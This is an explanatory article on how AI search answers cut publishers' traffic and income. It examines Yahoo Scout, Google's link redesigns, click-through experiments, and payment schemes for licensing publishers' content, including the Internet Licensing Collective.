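Nick Turley, who then led the team developing ChatGPT, wrote in a June 2023 memo that AI posed an "existential threat" to publishers. In February 2024 he wrote that AI products "are largely substitutive, period", and that they would become more so "as they get better". Parekh (2026), in *New revelations in human & AI ‘Fair Use’ data tug of war*, gives both dates, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, combines the two remarks, so that Turley seems to have made them at the same time.

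Both remarks became public on 17 September 2026 in a court memorandum from the publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The publishers quoted Turley to show that OpenAI knew its products would compete with their journalism, so they had a strong incentive to choose his most damaging sentences. OpenAI takes the opposite position in court, citing studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers are not commercial substitutes for the newspaper's work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

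In June 2023 ChatGPT could search the web only for some paying users, and Google had not yet released AI Overviews to the general public. Turley was therefore making a prediction without any record of lost visits to base it on. He was well placed to make it, but the published extracts don't include how many publishers he thought would fail. His later remark is more informative because it is about products that people were already using.

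### Whether AI search will run out of material

Lanzone's warning that AI companies will have nothing to build "great answers" from also has a counterpart in the unsealed documents. One Microsoft document described a "doom loop" that would "hurt the performance of our models and the entire web at the same time", according to Moren (2026), in *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns*. The argument has four steps:

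1. AI answers reduce visits to publishers.
2. Publishers with fewer visits earn less.
3. Publishers that earn less produce less new material.
4. With less new material to draw on, AI answers get worse.

Experiments on AI Overviews provide strong evidence that AI answers reduce visits. *The largest theft of labor in human history* (Constantin, 2026) also cites internal Microsoft figures in which the company's chatbot, Copilot, cut click-throughs to news sites by up to 94% compared with ordinary Bing search results.

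There is also some direct evidence about income. Padilla and colleagues found that after people started using chatbots, they saw significantly fewer display ads, which many publishers' pages carry. The drop was especially large among frequent visitors to online shops, who are likely to be valuable to advertisers. People in the study saw no significant drop in ads on search results pages, so publishers seem to have lost advertising while search engines kept theirs. But the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 mostly had no access to the live web and gave no links. The New York Times Company's results also show that a publisher can earn more from advertising while AI answers spread.

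The amount of new material lost when income falls is less clear. Business Insider's staff cuts show how such a loss could happen, although a smaller staff doesn't necessarily cut its most original work. Padilla and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Sun and Zhu, who found that bloggers produced better material after they began to earn money from ads. It seems reasonable to expect worse material when that income disappears.

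They also cite research showing that people asked fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT appeared, and that editing declined more on Wikipedia articles that overlapped with what ChatGPT could answer. These studies show that AI can reduce the supply of new material, but contributors to both sites are unpaid, so lost income can't explain the declines. Programmers who get an answer from a chatbot don't need to post a question, so nobody writes a public answer that others can find.

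Other research suggests that AI can increase supply. Goldberg and Lam found in 2025 that AI-generated creative goods crowded out existing producers but raised variety, average quality and total sales. News may be different, because a language model can write a story about a council meeting only if somebody has recorded what happened there.

Nobody has yet shown that AI answers get worse as publishers decline, and the support for this claim comes from opinions inside Microsoft. According to Parekh, Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, wrote that large AI models "are a product that destroys its supply chain". Microsoft told the court that Hecht was a research academic, not a decision maker, and that it employed him "to present divergent and asymmetric perspectives". His role explains why the company didn't adopt his view, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

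Closures would probably affect AI answers very unevenly, because an AI search engine needs only one good source for a fact. Suppose each outlet that covers a subject has a 50% chance of closing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them close is 50% for a subject with one outlet, about 3% with five, and about 0.1% with ten. The real chances of losing every source are higher, because outlets with the same kind of business tend to fail together. Even so, answers about the Oscars could stay good long after answers about a small town's school board had become useless.

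The web is unlikely to run short of text in the meantime. The publishers suing OpenAI calculated that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. They cited Prism News, which they said ran 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. An AI search engine could therefore still find plenty of pages about the school board, even if nobody who wrote them had attended a meeting.

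"Doom loop" also implies that the damage feeds on itself, which is clearer in a publisher's finances than in the quality of AI answers. A site that loses visits cuts its staff, publishes less, and then loses more visits because it has fewer pages to find. Worse AI answers would slow the decline by giving people a reason to go back to publishers' sites, but only if people noticed that the answers were worse. A fluent answer based on poor sources can be hard to tell from a good one.

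## Better links as the remedy, and Yahoo's own AI search

Lanzone wants AI companies to link more prominently to the pages behind their answers. Better links can send publishers readers who would have liked to see the source but missed the link. They help much less when the answer already gives readers enough information, which the little evidence available suggests is more common. Yahoo built its AI search around visible links, and Google has redesigned its own several times, but neither company has published figures on how many visits publishers gain.

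### How Yahoo Scout works

Yahoo (2026) released Scout on 27 January as a beta, or test version, for its nearly 250 million users in the United States. Scout's main language model is Anthropic's Claude, and it grounds its answers in web pages that a Microsoft service finds through Bing. Yahoo adds its own articles, its records of how people use its sites, and a knowledge graph, a database of people, companies and other things and the connections between them. Yahoo has relied on Bing or Google to run its search engine since 2009, according to Fast Company Middle East.

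Every Scout answer cites its sources in the text and links to them, which Lanzone described as a way to "reestablish the social contract", according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Search Engine Land described blue highlights that appear when the reader points at a link, and a purple "Read more" box. Near Media's *Scout* calls the links prominent and branded, so readers can see whose page they lead to.

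In November 2026 Yahoo took Scout out of beta and rebuilt its ordinary search page around it. Schwartz (2026) explained in *Yahoo Launches Pivot Search, Yahoo Scout App & More* that the new version, Pivot Search, lets people switch between a list of links and a Scout answer. This option could help publishers more than any link design, because a plain list of links contains no answer that could replace a visit to their sites. But Yahoo suggests a Scout answer for comparisons and step-by-step instructions, the kinds of search that review and how-to sites depend on.

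Yahoo's own promotion of Scout shows the difficulty. In its January announcement, Yahoo described a shopping feature that condenses expert articles and user discussions into recommendations with links to buy the products, and promised "No more opening endless tabs". Some of those tabs would have been publishers' reviews, and the reviewer loses its commission when a link goes straight to the shop.

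Yahoo has not published a click-through rate for Scout. At the launch, it told Search Engine Land that it did not yet know the rate. By November, Yahoo had counted more than three billion answers, but its announcement, reprinted as Editor and Publisher's *After delivering more than 3 billion answers, Yahoo Scout exits beta* (2026), gave no figure for clicks. Lanzone has said that Yahoo "bent over backwards" to send traffic to publishers, Search Engine Land reported. That effort is visible in Scout's design, but outsiders can't check how much traffic publishers get from it.

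Scout is also too small to make up for what publishers have lost elsewhere. Its three billion answers in a little over nine months average about 10 million a day. *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) says Google's search engine and other products send "billions of clicks per day" to websites. If that means at least two billion, Scout would add at most about half of 1% even if every answer led to a click. Its links could matter much more as an example for larger companies to copy.

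### What Yahoo stands to gain

Masters of Scale's *Can Yahoo’s brand rise again?* mentions that Lanzone ran the dating app Tinder before he joined Yahoo. He is now trying to rebuild a company that lost its lead in search to Google. Yahoo once paid Google to run the search box on its site, a decision Lanzone calls its "original sin", according to Metacast's *Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone on reviving the web's homepage*.

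Lanzone doesn't expect to win Google's users back soon. "Nobody chooses" Yahoo over Google, he said on a podcast that Search Engine Land quoted, and Yahoo's searches come from people already on its sites for something else. Scout gives those people a reason to search there more often. Lanzone hopes it will keep sending traffic through Yahoo's other services, Fortune (2026) reported. Yahoo also plans to offer advertisers new ways to reach people who use AI search.

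This seems at odds with his statement at the summit, reported by Abu-Fadel, that Yahoo wants to be a gateway to the rest of the internet again. Scout's links can lead to Yahoo's own pages, as AdExchanger pointed out. In Yahoo Finance, Scout draws on the site's own coverage and data as well as other sources, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI tools for NBA fans and investors* (2026), and readers can question it without leaving the page. A count of all clicks on Scout's links would therefore overstate the traffic other publishers receive, unless Yahoo excluded clicks to its own sites.

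Yahoo's interests partly coincide with those of other publishers, because it gets much of its material from them and so has reason to want them to survive. It publishes about 30,000 licensed stories and other items a day, according to Fast Company Middle East, and has sold the technology news sites Engadget and TechCrunch.

These interests could lead Lanzone to warn about AI search whether or not the warning was true. Whether he is right depends on what readers do when they see an AI answer, and the two experiments on AI Overviews provide evidence about that independent of his motives.

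His motive is a better reason to be cautious about claims that rest on his word alone, such as how much Scout helps publishers. It may also have influenced his choice to single out AI Mode, although AI Overviews appear on far more searches and have probably taken many more clicks from publishers. His remedy also suits Yahoo, which already offers prominent links but would have to change its product to give shorter answers. Yahoo did accept one cost in November, when it agreed to pay publishers through a licensing collective, according to Guaglione (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*.

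### Google's changes to its links

Google has repeatedly adjusted the links in its AI answers. In August 2024 it tested links inside the text of AI Overviews and said in *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* that they were "driving higher traffic to publisher sites", but gave no figures. In December 2025 it put more links into the text of AI Mode and added short explanations of why a page might be worth visiting, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025).

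Hema Budaraju, a vice-president at Google Search, announced five more changes in May 2026. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, listed:

- links beside the sentence or bullet point they relate to
- a small preview, with details such as the site's name or the page's title, when someone on a computer points at a link
- suggestions for further reading at the end of many answers
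- labels on links to news sites that the reader subscribes to
- previews of forum and social media posts, with the name of the writer or community

Budaraju wrote that in early tests people were "significantly more likely" to click links labelled as their subscriptions, but again gave no numbers. The label may help a newspaper keep its subscribers, but it can't be used for a free recipe site, which has no subscriptions.

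In October, six days before Lanzone spoke, Google announced another round of changes to its links in *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026). Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* that Google had made "continued and substantial increases" in the number of links within answers and was placing them higher more often. Links at the end of some answers would get pictures and "a more clickable design". For some searches, Google would test a section at the top for official websites. It was also testing links on the names of publishers and creators in AI Mode's video results, but Schwartz (2026) noted in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again* that these lead first to a profile page on Google.

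Google gave no click figures with the October changes. Some site owners could already see how often their pages appeared in AI answers, and Schwartz asked for click counts too. Google replied only that it would "introduce additional metrics over time". Even with those counts, a publisher can't tell how many visitors it would have had without the AI answers.

Google's statements about its tests also lack that comparison, because the tests compare one way of showing links with another. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews cut organic clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search. Links inside the overview supplied about 8% of clicks, or roughly 0.03 per search. If a new design doubled the clicks on those links and took none from the links below, Google could accurately report a 100% increase, but organic clicks would rise only to 0.41 per search, and the loss would shrink from 38% to 33%. To make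 up the whole loss, the links inside the overview would need about 0.26 clicks per search, nearly nine times as many as before.

The experiment ran in January and February 2026, before the May and October changes, so today's overviews may reduce publishers' clicks somewhat less. Publishers' traffic shows no sign of recovery. Search's share of North American publishers' pageviews fell slightly in the quarter after the May changes, and in November Ziff Davis reported another drop in its Google referrals, according to Southern. But overviews were spreading to more searches in 2026, which could have hidden a benefit from better links.

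### Readers who miss the source and readers who don't need it

Suppose that 100 readers would have clicked through to a website if they had seen no AI answer, and that the answer stops 38 of them. Some of the 38 would have opened the source if they had noticed it, or if they had known where the link led. The others stopped because they had what they wanted. If *m* is the share of the 38 who missed the source, and *r* is the share of that group whom better links bring back, the number of readers still lost is

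38 × (1 − *m* × *r*)

Perfect links (*r* = 1) would still leave 28.5 readers lost if a quarter had missed the source, but only 9.5 if three-quarters had. The effect of Lanzone's remedy therefore depends heavily on *m*, the share who missed the source, which neither Yahoo nor Google has publicly estimated.

The value of *m* must vary with the question. Someone who asks what temperature to roast a chicken at needs one number, and a larger link won't make them need a recipe. Someone planning a long bicycle trip along the California coast, one of Google's examples from May, can use a detailed route guide even after reading the summary. The examples in Google's posts tend to be more like the bicycle trip.

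Sources could have been more visible. Chapekis and colleagues note that in April 2025, overviews on computers highlighted at most three sources unless the user clicked to see more. People in their study very rarely clicked on cited sources, which could mean either that they overlooked the links or that they had no use for them.

Links can also create new interest. Google's suggestions for further reading might lead someone who asked about parks to an article on a restored stream in Seoul. This resembles the market expansion that economists found with Google News, and it is the strongest argument that better links could do more than recover lost visits. But the publisher that gains may not be the one whose page supplied the answer.

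### A test of link placement

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested whether the placement of sources changes what people do. The researchers paid 394 Americans to research a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal healthcare, and write a short essay on it. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of a chatbot that searched the web. One version showed no sources, and the other four showed the same details of each source (its title, site and a piece of its text) in different places.

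| Where the details appeared | Times each person pointed at a source | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|
| In a list that stayed closed until the user opened it | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| On a card that appeared when the user pointed at a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| In a list below each answer | 26.7 | Between 0.32 and 0.85 |
| In a sidebar next to the text | 24.0 | Between 0.32 and 0.85 |

People moved their cursors over the sources roughly five to seven times as often when the details were always visible, but they clicked most with the closed list. If they had mainly failed to click because they didn't notice the sources, the visible layouts should have gotten the most clicks. Cursor movement is an imperfect sign of attention, since a cursor can cross a source while someone scrolls, but the result suggests that many people saw the sources and chose not to open them.

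Clicks were rare in every version. Participants sent the chatbot between four and five messages on average, so even the closed list received fewer than one click for every five answers. He and Liu had asked for an essay based on accurate information, which should have given people more reason than usual to check. But everyone received the same $3, so those who spent longer reading sources earned less per hour.

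The card that appeared on hover got the fewest clicks. He and Liu suggest that the preview may have told people enough that they didn't need to click. Google's May preview works similarly, but Google expects it to make people more confident about clicking. Google's examples mainly show the site's name and the page's title, while He and Liu's card included text from the page, so Google's preview may be less likely to replace a visit. The ranking of the four layouts is also uncertain, because only about 80 people used each one and He and Liu report no statistical test of the difference in clicks.

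### An experiment on links and length

He and Liu moved the sources around but didn't vary how much the answers told people, which may matter more. A one-sentence answer leaves the reader more to find out than five paragraphs do. An experiment that could separate the two explanations would randomly give people one of four kinds of answer:

| | Ordinary links | Prominent links |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | A | B |
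| Short answer | C | D |

A fifth group, E, would see only a list of links. If B clicked nearly as often as E, readers had mostly been missing the sources, and Lanzone's remedy would work. If B clicked only slightly more often than A, but C clicked much more often, readers had mostly been getting what they needed from the full answer, and publishers would recover visits only if search engines gave people less information.

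The researchers would have to count all clicks to publishers, because prominent links might only take clicks from the list below them. They would also need to include phones and record how satisfied people were. If short answers annoyed people, a search engine that adopted them could lose users to one that gave full answers.

Outside researchers would struggle to recruit enough people to run this. Agarwal and Sen measured a loss of 0.23 clicks per search with fewer than 400 people in each of their two main groups. Doubling the clicks on an overview's links would add only 0.03 clicks per search. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so detecting this gain with the same confidence would take about 60 times as many people, or more than 20,000 in each group.

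Google and Yahoo could quickly find that many people among their own users. Google already compares link designs, so it would need to add a group without AI answers and publish the totals. Yahoo's Pivot Search already has both a list of links and an AI answer to compare. If Scout's links work as well as Lanzone says, publishing the results would be good advertising for Yahoo.

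## Paying publishers for the content in AI answers

A reader who already has what they need from an AI answer won't click a link, however prominent, so the publisher can gain from that reader only if the AI company pays for the material. Some AI companies pay, but most of the money goes to a few large publishers under private contracts. The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that launched three weeks after Lanzone spoke, lets smaller sites sell access to their pages as a group. It started with one customer, Yahoo, and won't disclose how much Yahoo pays.

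Prebid, the organisation behind some widely used software for auctioning ads, has published a guide to these payments. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, summarised it. An AI company can pay for each page its crawler fetches, pay for each use of a page, share its revenue, or negotiate a contract with one publisher. The main schemes compare as follows:

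| Scheme | Who pays | What counts | Who sets the price | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deal | One AI company | Whatever the contract specifies, often a fixed sum | The two sides negotiate | Publishers too small to be worth a negotiation |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | AI companies that accept the charge | Pages fetched | The publisher, from $0.001 a page | Sites that don't use Cloudflare |
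| Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace | AI companies that buy through it, including Microsoft | Uses of the content | The publisher sets its terms | At launch, all but eight invited publishers |
| Google's AI contribution pilot | Google | "Significant" contributions to answers | Google | Publishers that Google hasn't approached |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Each licensee, starting with Yahoo | Weighted uses in answers | The collective and the licensee | Sites that haven't joined, and members whose pages are rarely used |

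### Direct deals

The best-known contract is between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. It is reportedly worth $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. That is about $50 million a year, or around 0.6% of News Corp's annual revenue of roughly $8.5 billion.

Rob Kelly, a podcast host who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, thinks this comparison makes the deal look too small. He argued in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that licence fees are "gravy", close to pure profit, because the publisher has already paid for the articles. A business with a 10% profit margin would need $500 million in sales to make the same $50 million.

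Few publishers have such a contract. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Digital Content Next, 2026) says that OpenAI has signed agreements with about 35 publishers and that Thomson Reuters reported $33 million in AI licensing revenue. In October 2026, Pachal warned publishers still waiting for a deal that "the line may have stopped moving" (*AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*). A month later, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a new multi-year agreement for the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, so some famous publishers are evidently still getting deals.

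The deals increasingly cover the use of publishers' material in AI answers, which replaces visits to their sites. Kelly said that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that training is now the emphasis in only 40% to 50%, as companies pay more for material to use in answers. Some contracts also bring in customers. Yelp's deal with OpenAI includes a button for requesting a quote, so someone who asks ChatGPT about plumbers can become a sales lead for Yelp. A newspaper could sell subscriptions in the same way, but a free recipe site would have little to sell.

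Direct deals used to bring publishers more clicks as well as money, but publishers can no longer count on them to protect their traffic. Brookings reports that publishers with contracts at first had much higher click-through rates in AI products than other publishers. By the end of 2025 that advantage had nearly disappeared, and click-through rates from AI systems had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level.

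Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in an awkward position because they have neither the lawyers of big publishers nor the small publishers' advantage of mostly wanting to be discovered. Brookings found that local newspapers, publishers in languages other than English and specialist outlets were "effectively absent" from the licensing market. Writers may miss out too. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, points out that fees go to whoever owns the rights, often the publisher.

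### Paying by the page or by the use

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets publishers charge AI companies for access to their pages. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can respond with a price and a standard web code that means "payment required". The crawler gets the page only if it accepts the charge. Cloudflare then bills the AI company and passes the money on to the publisher, minus an undisclosed share.

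The publisher can check the bill against its own server records, because each charge matches a request there. PPC Land's *Next Net and Sundial pair four media brands with Nvidia* dates Cloudflare's service to July 2025, but it was still in closed testing in November 2026, and Cloudflare had not named any crawler that pays.

At the minimum price of $0.001, a thousand fetches bring in $1. A thousand visits brought in $20 of advertising income in the earlier example, so the toll looks far too low. However, an AI company may fetch several pages for one answer, and most answers don't cost anyone a visit. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, an AI Overview removed 0.23 clicks per search. At two cents a visit, websites would lose

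0.23 × 2 cents = 0.46 cents per answer

The typical overview in the audit by Xu and colleagues cited eight pages. If an AI company fetched all eight afresh and paid the minimum price for each, it would pay 0.8 cents, which is more than websites lost in advertising. (The sites that lose the clicks aren't always the ones that supply the pages.)

If the company keeps its copies and uses the same eight pages to answer 100 questions, it still pays 0.8 cents, but websites lose 46 cents. The Prebid guide identifies this as the main limit of charging per fetch, since a crawler that stores a page "pays once, however many answers it later serves". A publisher could make up for this by charging nearly six cents a page, but it would have to guess how many answers each copy will serve.

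Payment per use solves that problem by charging each time a page contributes to an answer. Southern (2026) noted in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* that Cloudflare now has a Pay Per Use service alongside its toll. In Microsoft's marketplace, publishers set the terms on which AI companies can use their pages, and Microsoft reports the use. But publishers can't see their pages being used, so they have to trust the count from the buyer or the marketplace operator, which in Microsoft's case can be the same company.

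AI companies could also share the advertising income from each answer. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) describes how ProRata, an AI company, shows ads beside its answers and splits the proceeds equally between itself and the publishers whose material it used. To make up for the 0.46 cents lost per answer, the ads would have to earn 0.92 cents, or $9.20 per thousand answers, which is a plausible price for advertising. But Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money.

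### Google's monthly figure

Google's scheme may matter most to publishers, because Google sends them far more readers than any chatbot does and its AI Overviews have probably taken the most clicks. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, reported in September that Google had been quietly testing an "AI contribution pilot". Google pays participants when it judges that their content contributed significantly to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. Participants can leave at any time. Google had approached dozens of publishers, possibly more, and small and mid-sized ones were more interested than large ones.

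A participant sees a monthly payment in Search Console, Google's free reporting tool for site owners, but no explanation of how Google calculated it. One person quoted in the article called the scheme "quite black box". If the payment is $300, the publisher can't tell whether Google counted 300 uses at a dollar each or 300,000 at a tenth of a cent. It also can't tell which uses Google left out.

Requiring a contribution to be significant could exclude a lot of useful work. The overviews in the audit contained fewer than two claims per cited page, so many pages probably supplied only one or two facts. If Google considers one fact too small to count, a site could supply a fact to each of a million answers and earn nothing.

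Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the scheme looked more like a "legal fig leaf" than a meaningful payment. Google described it as an early experiment in how to pay for good material, and said it already helps publishers by sending them visitors and offering them tools. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, had reported in June that the company was exploring new kinds of AI partnership. The critics and Google could both be right, because Google can learn about pricing from a small experiment and also cite it in a dispute.

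Other platforms also do their own counting. YouTube applies its own formulas to about three million channels, and Apple divides News+ subscription income among publishers based on how long readers spend on their articles, according to AdExchanger's *On Neutral Ground*, an opinion column that argues for independent checks on such payments. Creators put up with these systems because the money is worth having. But a YouTube creator can at least see how many people watched each video, and Google could give publishers a similar count of paid uses without revealing its whole formula.

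### The Internet Licensing Collective

The collective began in September 2025 as the RSL Collective, named after the Really Simple Licensing technical standard. The standard lets a site add licence terms and prices to its robots.txt file (Tech Brew, 2025). The RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) listed Reddit, People Inc. and Yahoo among its first supporters.

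On 12 November 2026 it launched under its new name with more than 3,000 "media brands, content owners and publishing platforms". In *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*, Schwartz (2026) quotes this wording from its press release. A publishing platform can host many sites, so the number of sites may be much larger.

The RSL Collective is modelled on ASCAP, an American organisation that licenses music for songwriters. A radio station pays ASCAP one fee for a blanket licence, which lets it play anything in ASCAP's catalogue, and ASCAP divides the money among its members. John Boyden, RSL's head of partnerships, said AI companies could make one deal with the collective instead of 100,000 separate ones (Veseling, 2026, *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*).

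The strongest argument for collective licensing is that it spreads the cost of negotiating. Suppose a gardening site's pages are worth $500 a year to an AI company, but negotiating a contract costs each side $2,000 in staff and legal time. They won't make a deal, even if both would like one. If 3,000 sites share a single negotiation, the cost to each site is trivial.

Joining the collective is free. Members can choose which licences to accept and can keep existing contracts, and the collective aims to keep its running costs to 10% or less, according to *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026), an article for the Japanese trade site Media Innovation. Boyden said members could join one month and leave the next.

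#### What Yahoo pays

Yahoo pays a blanket fee, which member publishers share, to use their pages in Scout, its AI search engine. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, told Guaglione that the fee depends on "demand-side revenue", which presumably means what Yahoo earns from Scout's users and advertisers. He declined to say how much Yahoo pays.

Leeds also said the percentage rises with revenue. If a licensee paid 5% on revenue of $10 million and 10% on revenue of $100 million (these rates are invented), its fee would grow twentyfold, from $500,000 to $10million, while its revenue grew tenfold. Leeds argues that this leaves room for new companies, which can start using the catalogue before they make much money.

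The definition of revenue could matter as much as the percentage. Now that Scout is part of Yahoo's ordinary search page, someone may read a Scout answer and then click an ad next to the links. Yahoo could plausibly credit that income to either product, and a narrow definition would reduce the fee without changing the advertised rate.

The blanket fee also differs from what the collective first promised. RSL Collective's *Fair Compensation for Publishers and Creators* described royalties that AI companies would pay each time a publisher's work helped to generate an answer, so payments would have doubled if use doubled. Under the blanket fee, more use brings in more money only if it also raises the licensee's revenue. If use doubles and that revenue stays the same, publishers get half as much for each use.

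#### How the collective weighs each use

Leeds compared the system to Spotify, which divides its royalty pool according to how often people play each song. He added that "a song is a song", whereas AI products use web pages in different ways. Under the collective's rules, payment therefore depends on whether an AI product retrieved the content, used it for grounding or displayed it in the answer, and whether the answer credited the publisher. In Guaglione's example, the Associated Press would receive more for detailed election results that a product displays with credit than another publisher would for a page the product uses to check a fact.

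Paying more for displayed material makes sense because detailed results are more likely than a background check to replace a visit. It is less clear whether credit should raise or lower the payment. Only a credited publisher has a chance of gaining a click or a new regular reader, so a system meant to compensate for lost visits might pay more when there is no credit. But credit is evidence that the page supported the answer, and it lets publishers check part of the count, since they can see citations but not retrievals.

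### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose a licensee's fee leaves $1,000,000 to share between two publishers. Each publisher receives

payment = $1,000,000 × its weighted uses / all weighted uses

Assume that checking a fact counts as one point, grounding an answer without credit as two, and displaying details with credit as five. These weights and the numbers of uses are invented:

| | Points per use | Large publisher's uses | Small publisher's uses |
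|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checked | 1 | 500 million | 1 million |
| Answer grounded, no credit | 2 | 150 million | 1 million |
| Details displayed with credit | 5 | 40 million | 400,000 |
| Total points | | 1,000 million | 5 million |
| Payment | | $995,025 | $4,975 |

If every use counted equally, the small publisher would get $3,466 a year. The weights raise its payment by 44%, to $4,975, because answers display and credit its work more often, relative to its size. A specialist site with detailed original material could benefit similarly, although that amount wouldn't pay for a journalist.

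The small publisher's income also depends on how often the AI company uses the large one's pages. If that use doubled while the fee and the use of the small publisher's pages stayed the same, the small publisher's payment would fall to $2,494. Members therefore have a reason to publish as much as possible, including cheap machine-written pages designed for AI systems to retrieve. Spotify has had to deal with people who upload vast numbers of tracks and use bots to play them. The collective will need rules against similar schemes if its pool becomes large enough to attract them.

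The small publisher's $4,975 payment equals the advertising income from about 249,000 visits at $20 per thousand. AI answers used its content 2.4 million times, so the payment would cover its losses if it lost no more than about one visit for every ten uses. If each answer draws on eight pages and leads to 0.23 lost clicks, the publisher would lose only about one visit for every 35 uses, and the payment would be well above its losses.

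But a real pool would have to cover many more uses than this one does. Scout produces about 10 million answers a day, or 3.65 billion a year. If each draws on eight pages, that makes about 29 billion uses. A million dollars would then come to 3.4 cents per thousand uses, while websites would lose about 58 cents in advertising. To cover the loss, Yahoo would have to pay

3.65 billion × 0.46 cents = about $17 million a year

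This assumes that a Scout answer removes as many clicks as an AI Overview, which nobody outside Yahoo can check. It also includes losses at sites that don't belong to the collective. If Yahoo's fee is well below $17 million, it probably doesn't make up for the lost visits, though publishers may still welcome it.

### Mather's estimate

Some of the collective's supporters expect very large sums. Boyden called licensing "a $100 billion opportunity for publishers". On the day of the launch, Mather Economics, a firm that analyses data for publishers, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. It said these payments could exceed the American market for display advertising, the kind that appears on web pages, within three years.

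久遠 describes the estimate as Mather's own analysis, which suggests that the collective didn't commission it. But Mather works for the industry that would receive the money, and the timing helped the collective promote its launch. The two forecasts also imply a very large AI industry. For publishers to receive $100 billion a year, AI companies would need annual revenue of $286 billion at the 35% rate, or $667 billion at 15%.

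According to Guaglione, Mather started from the current revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and used a model that includes scaling laws for training data. A scaling law is a formula for how an AI model improves as its developer adds data or computing power. Suppose the part of a model's error that more data could remove is proportional to

*D*^−0.3

where *D* is the amount of data. (The exponent is for illustration, and Mather may have used another.) Losing half the data would increase that error by 23%. Losing a single publisher that supplied 0.1% of the data would increase it by 0.03%. It would take 500 such publishers to make up half the data, but their separate effects add up to only 15%. An AI company would therefore hardly miss any one of them, but losing all of them together would hurt it more than the individual losses suggest. This is a good reason for publishers to bargain as a group.

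It is a weaker reason to expect 15% to 35% of revenue. A calculation of this kind estimates how much the content contributes, but companies often pay much less than that for something they can get in other ways. In music, Spotify pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to rights owners because it would have nothing to play without them, while American radio stations pay each of the biggest songwriters' collectives only about 2%.

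Mather's calculation also fits Yahoo's licence poorly, because it relies on scaling laws for training data, which concern how companies build models, whereas Yahoo pays to use pages in Scout's answers. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from programming tools, and newspapers and recipe sites contribute little to these when people use them. The head of an existing British collective, which pays publishers more than £50 million a year for older kinds of copying, was more cautious. Digiday reported him as saying that it was too early to calculate what AI licences would bring in.

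### Why an AI company would pay

The most basic objection is that AI companies can often take the same pages for free. Boyden himself said that for the vast majority of publishers, "compensation today is effectively zero". A payment system based on robots.txt works only if crawlers obey the file, and Tech Brew noted that AI companies have faced accusations of getting around it. Publishers also need an AI company's cooperation to charge per answer, because only the company knows what went into each answer.

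Leeds replied that sharing revenue means publishers do well when AI companies do. That is true once a company has signed, but it doesn't explain why the company would sign. If Yahoo pays for pages that a competitor uses for free, Yahoo has higher costs than the competitor for the same material.

Yahoo says the licence improves Scout. Eric Feng, who runs Yahoo's research group, said AI answers are "only as good as the sources behind them", and his colleague Brian Provost said the deal would give Scout access to more trusted content. The deal could give Yahoo an advantage if members let Scout use pages that they withhold from its competitors. A company may also pay to reduce its legal risk, which varies with how it uses the content.

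Yahoo is not a typical customer, however, because it is a publisher itself and supported the collective from the start. Its licence shows that the system can attract a buyer, but a licence with OpenAI or Google would be much better evidence that AI companies in general are willing to pay.

Even some supporters have low expectations. RSL Collective's *The Collective Rights Platform for the AI-first Internet* lists the Australian lifestyle site Man of Many among its backers. Scott Purcell, the site's co-founder, said in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that anyone who expected AI licensing to save publishers was "absolutely kidding themselves". He thought News Corp had made a good deal but other publishers were wrong to treat it as normal. Joining the collective is free, so it makes sense even for a site that expects to earn very little.

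Even when use is counted honestly, payment by use can also underpay outlets whose reporting is essential to only a few answers. Pachal argues that AI companies should pay for the whole library behind their answers as well as for the pages they use. The only outlet that covers a small town's school board might contribute to a few hundred answers a year and earn less than a dollar. Those answers would be impossible without its reporting, which costs the same to produce however many people ask. A collective could reserve part of its pool for members that are the only source on a subject, but larger members would have to accept smaller payments, and someone would have to decide which sources were irreplaceable.

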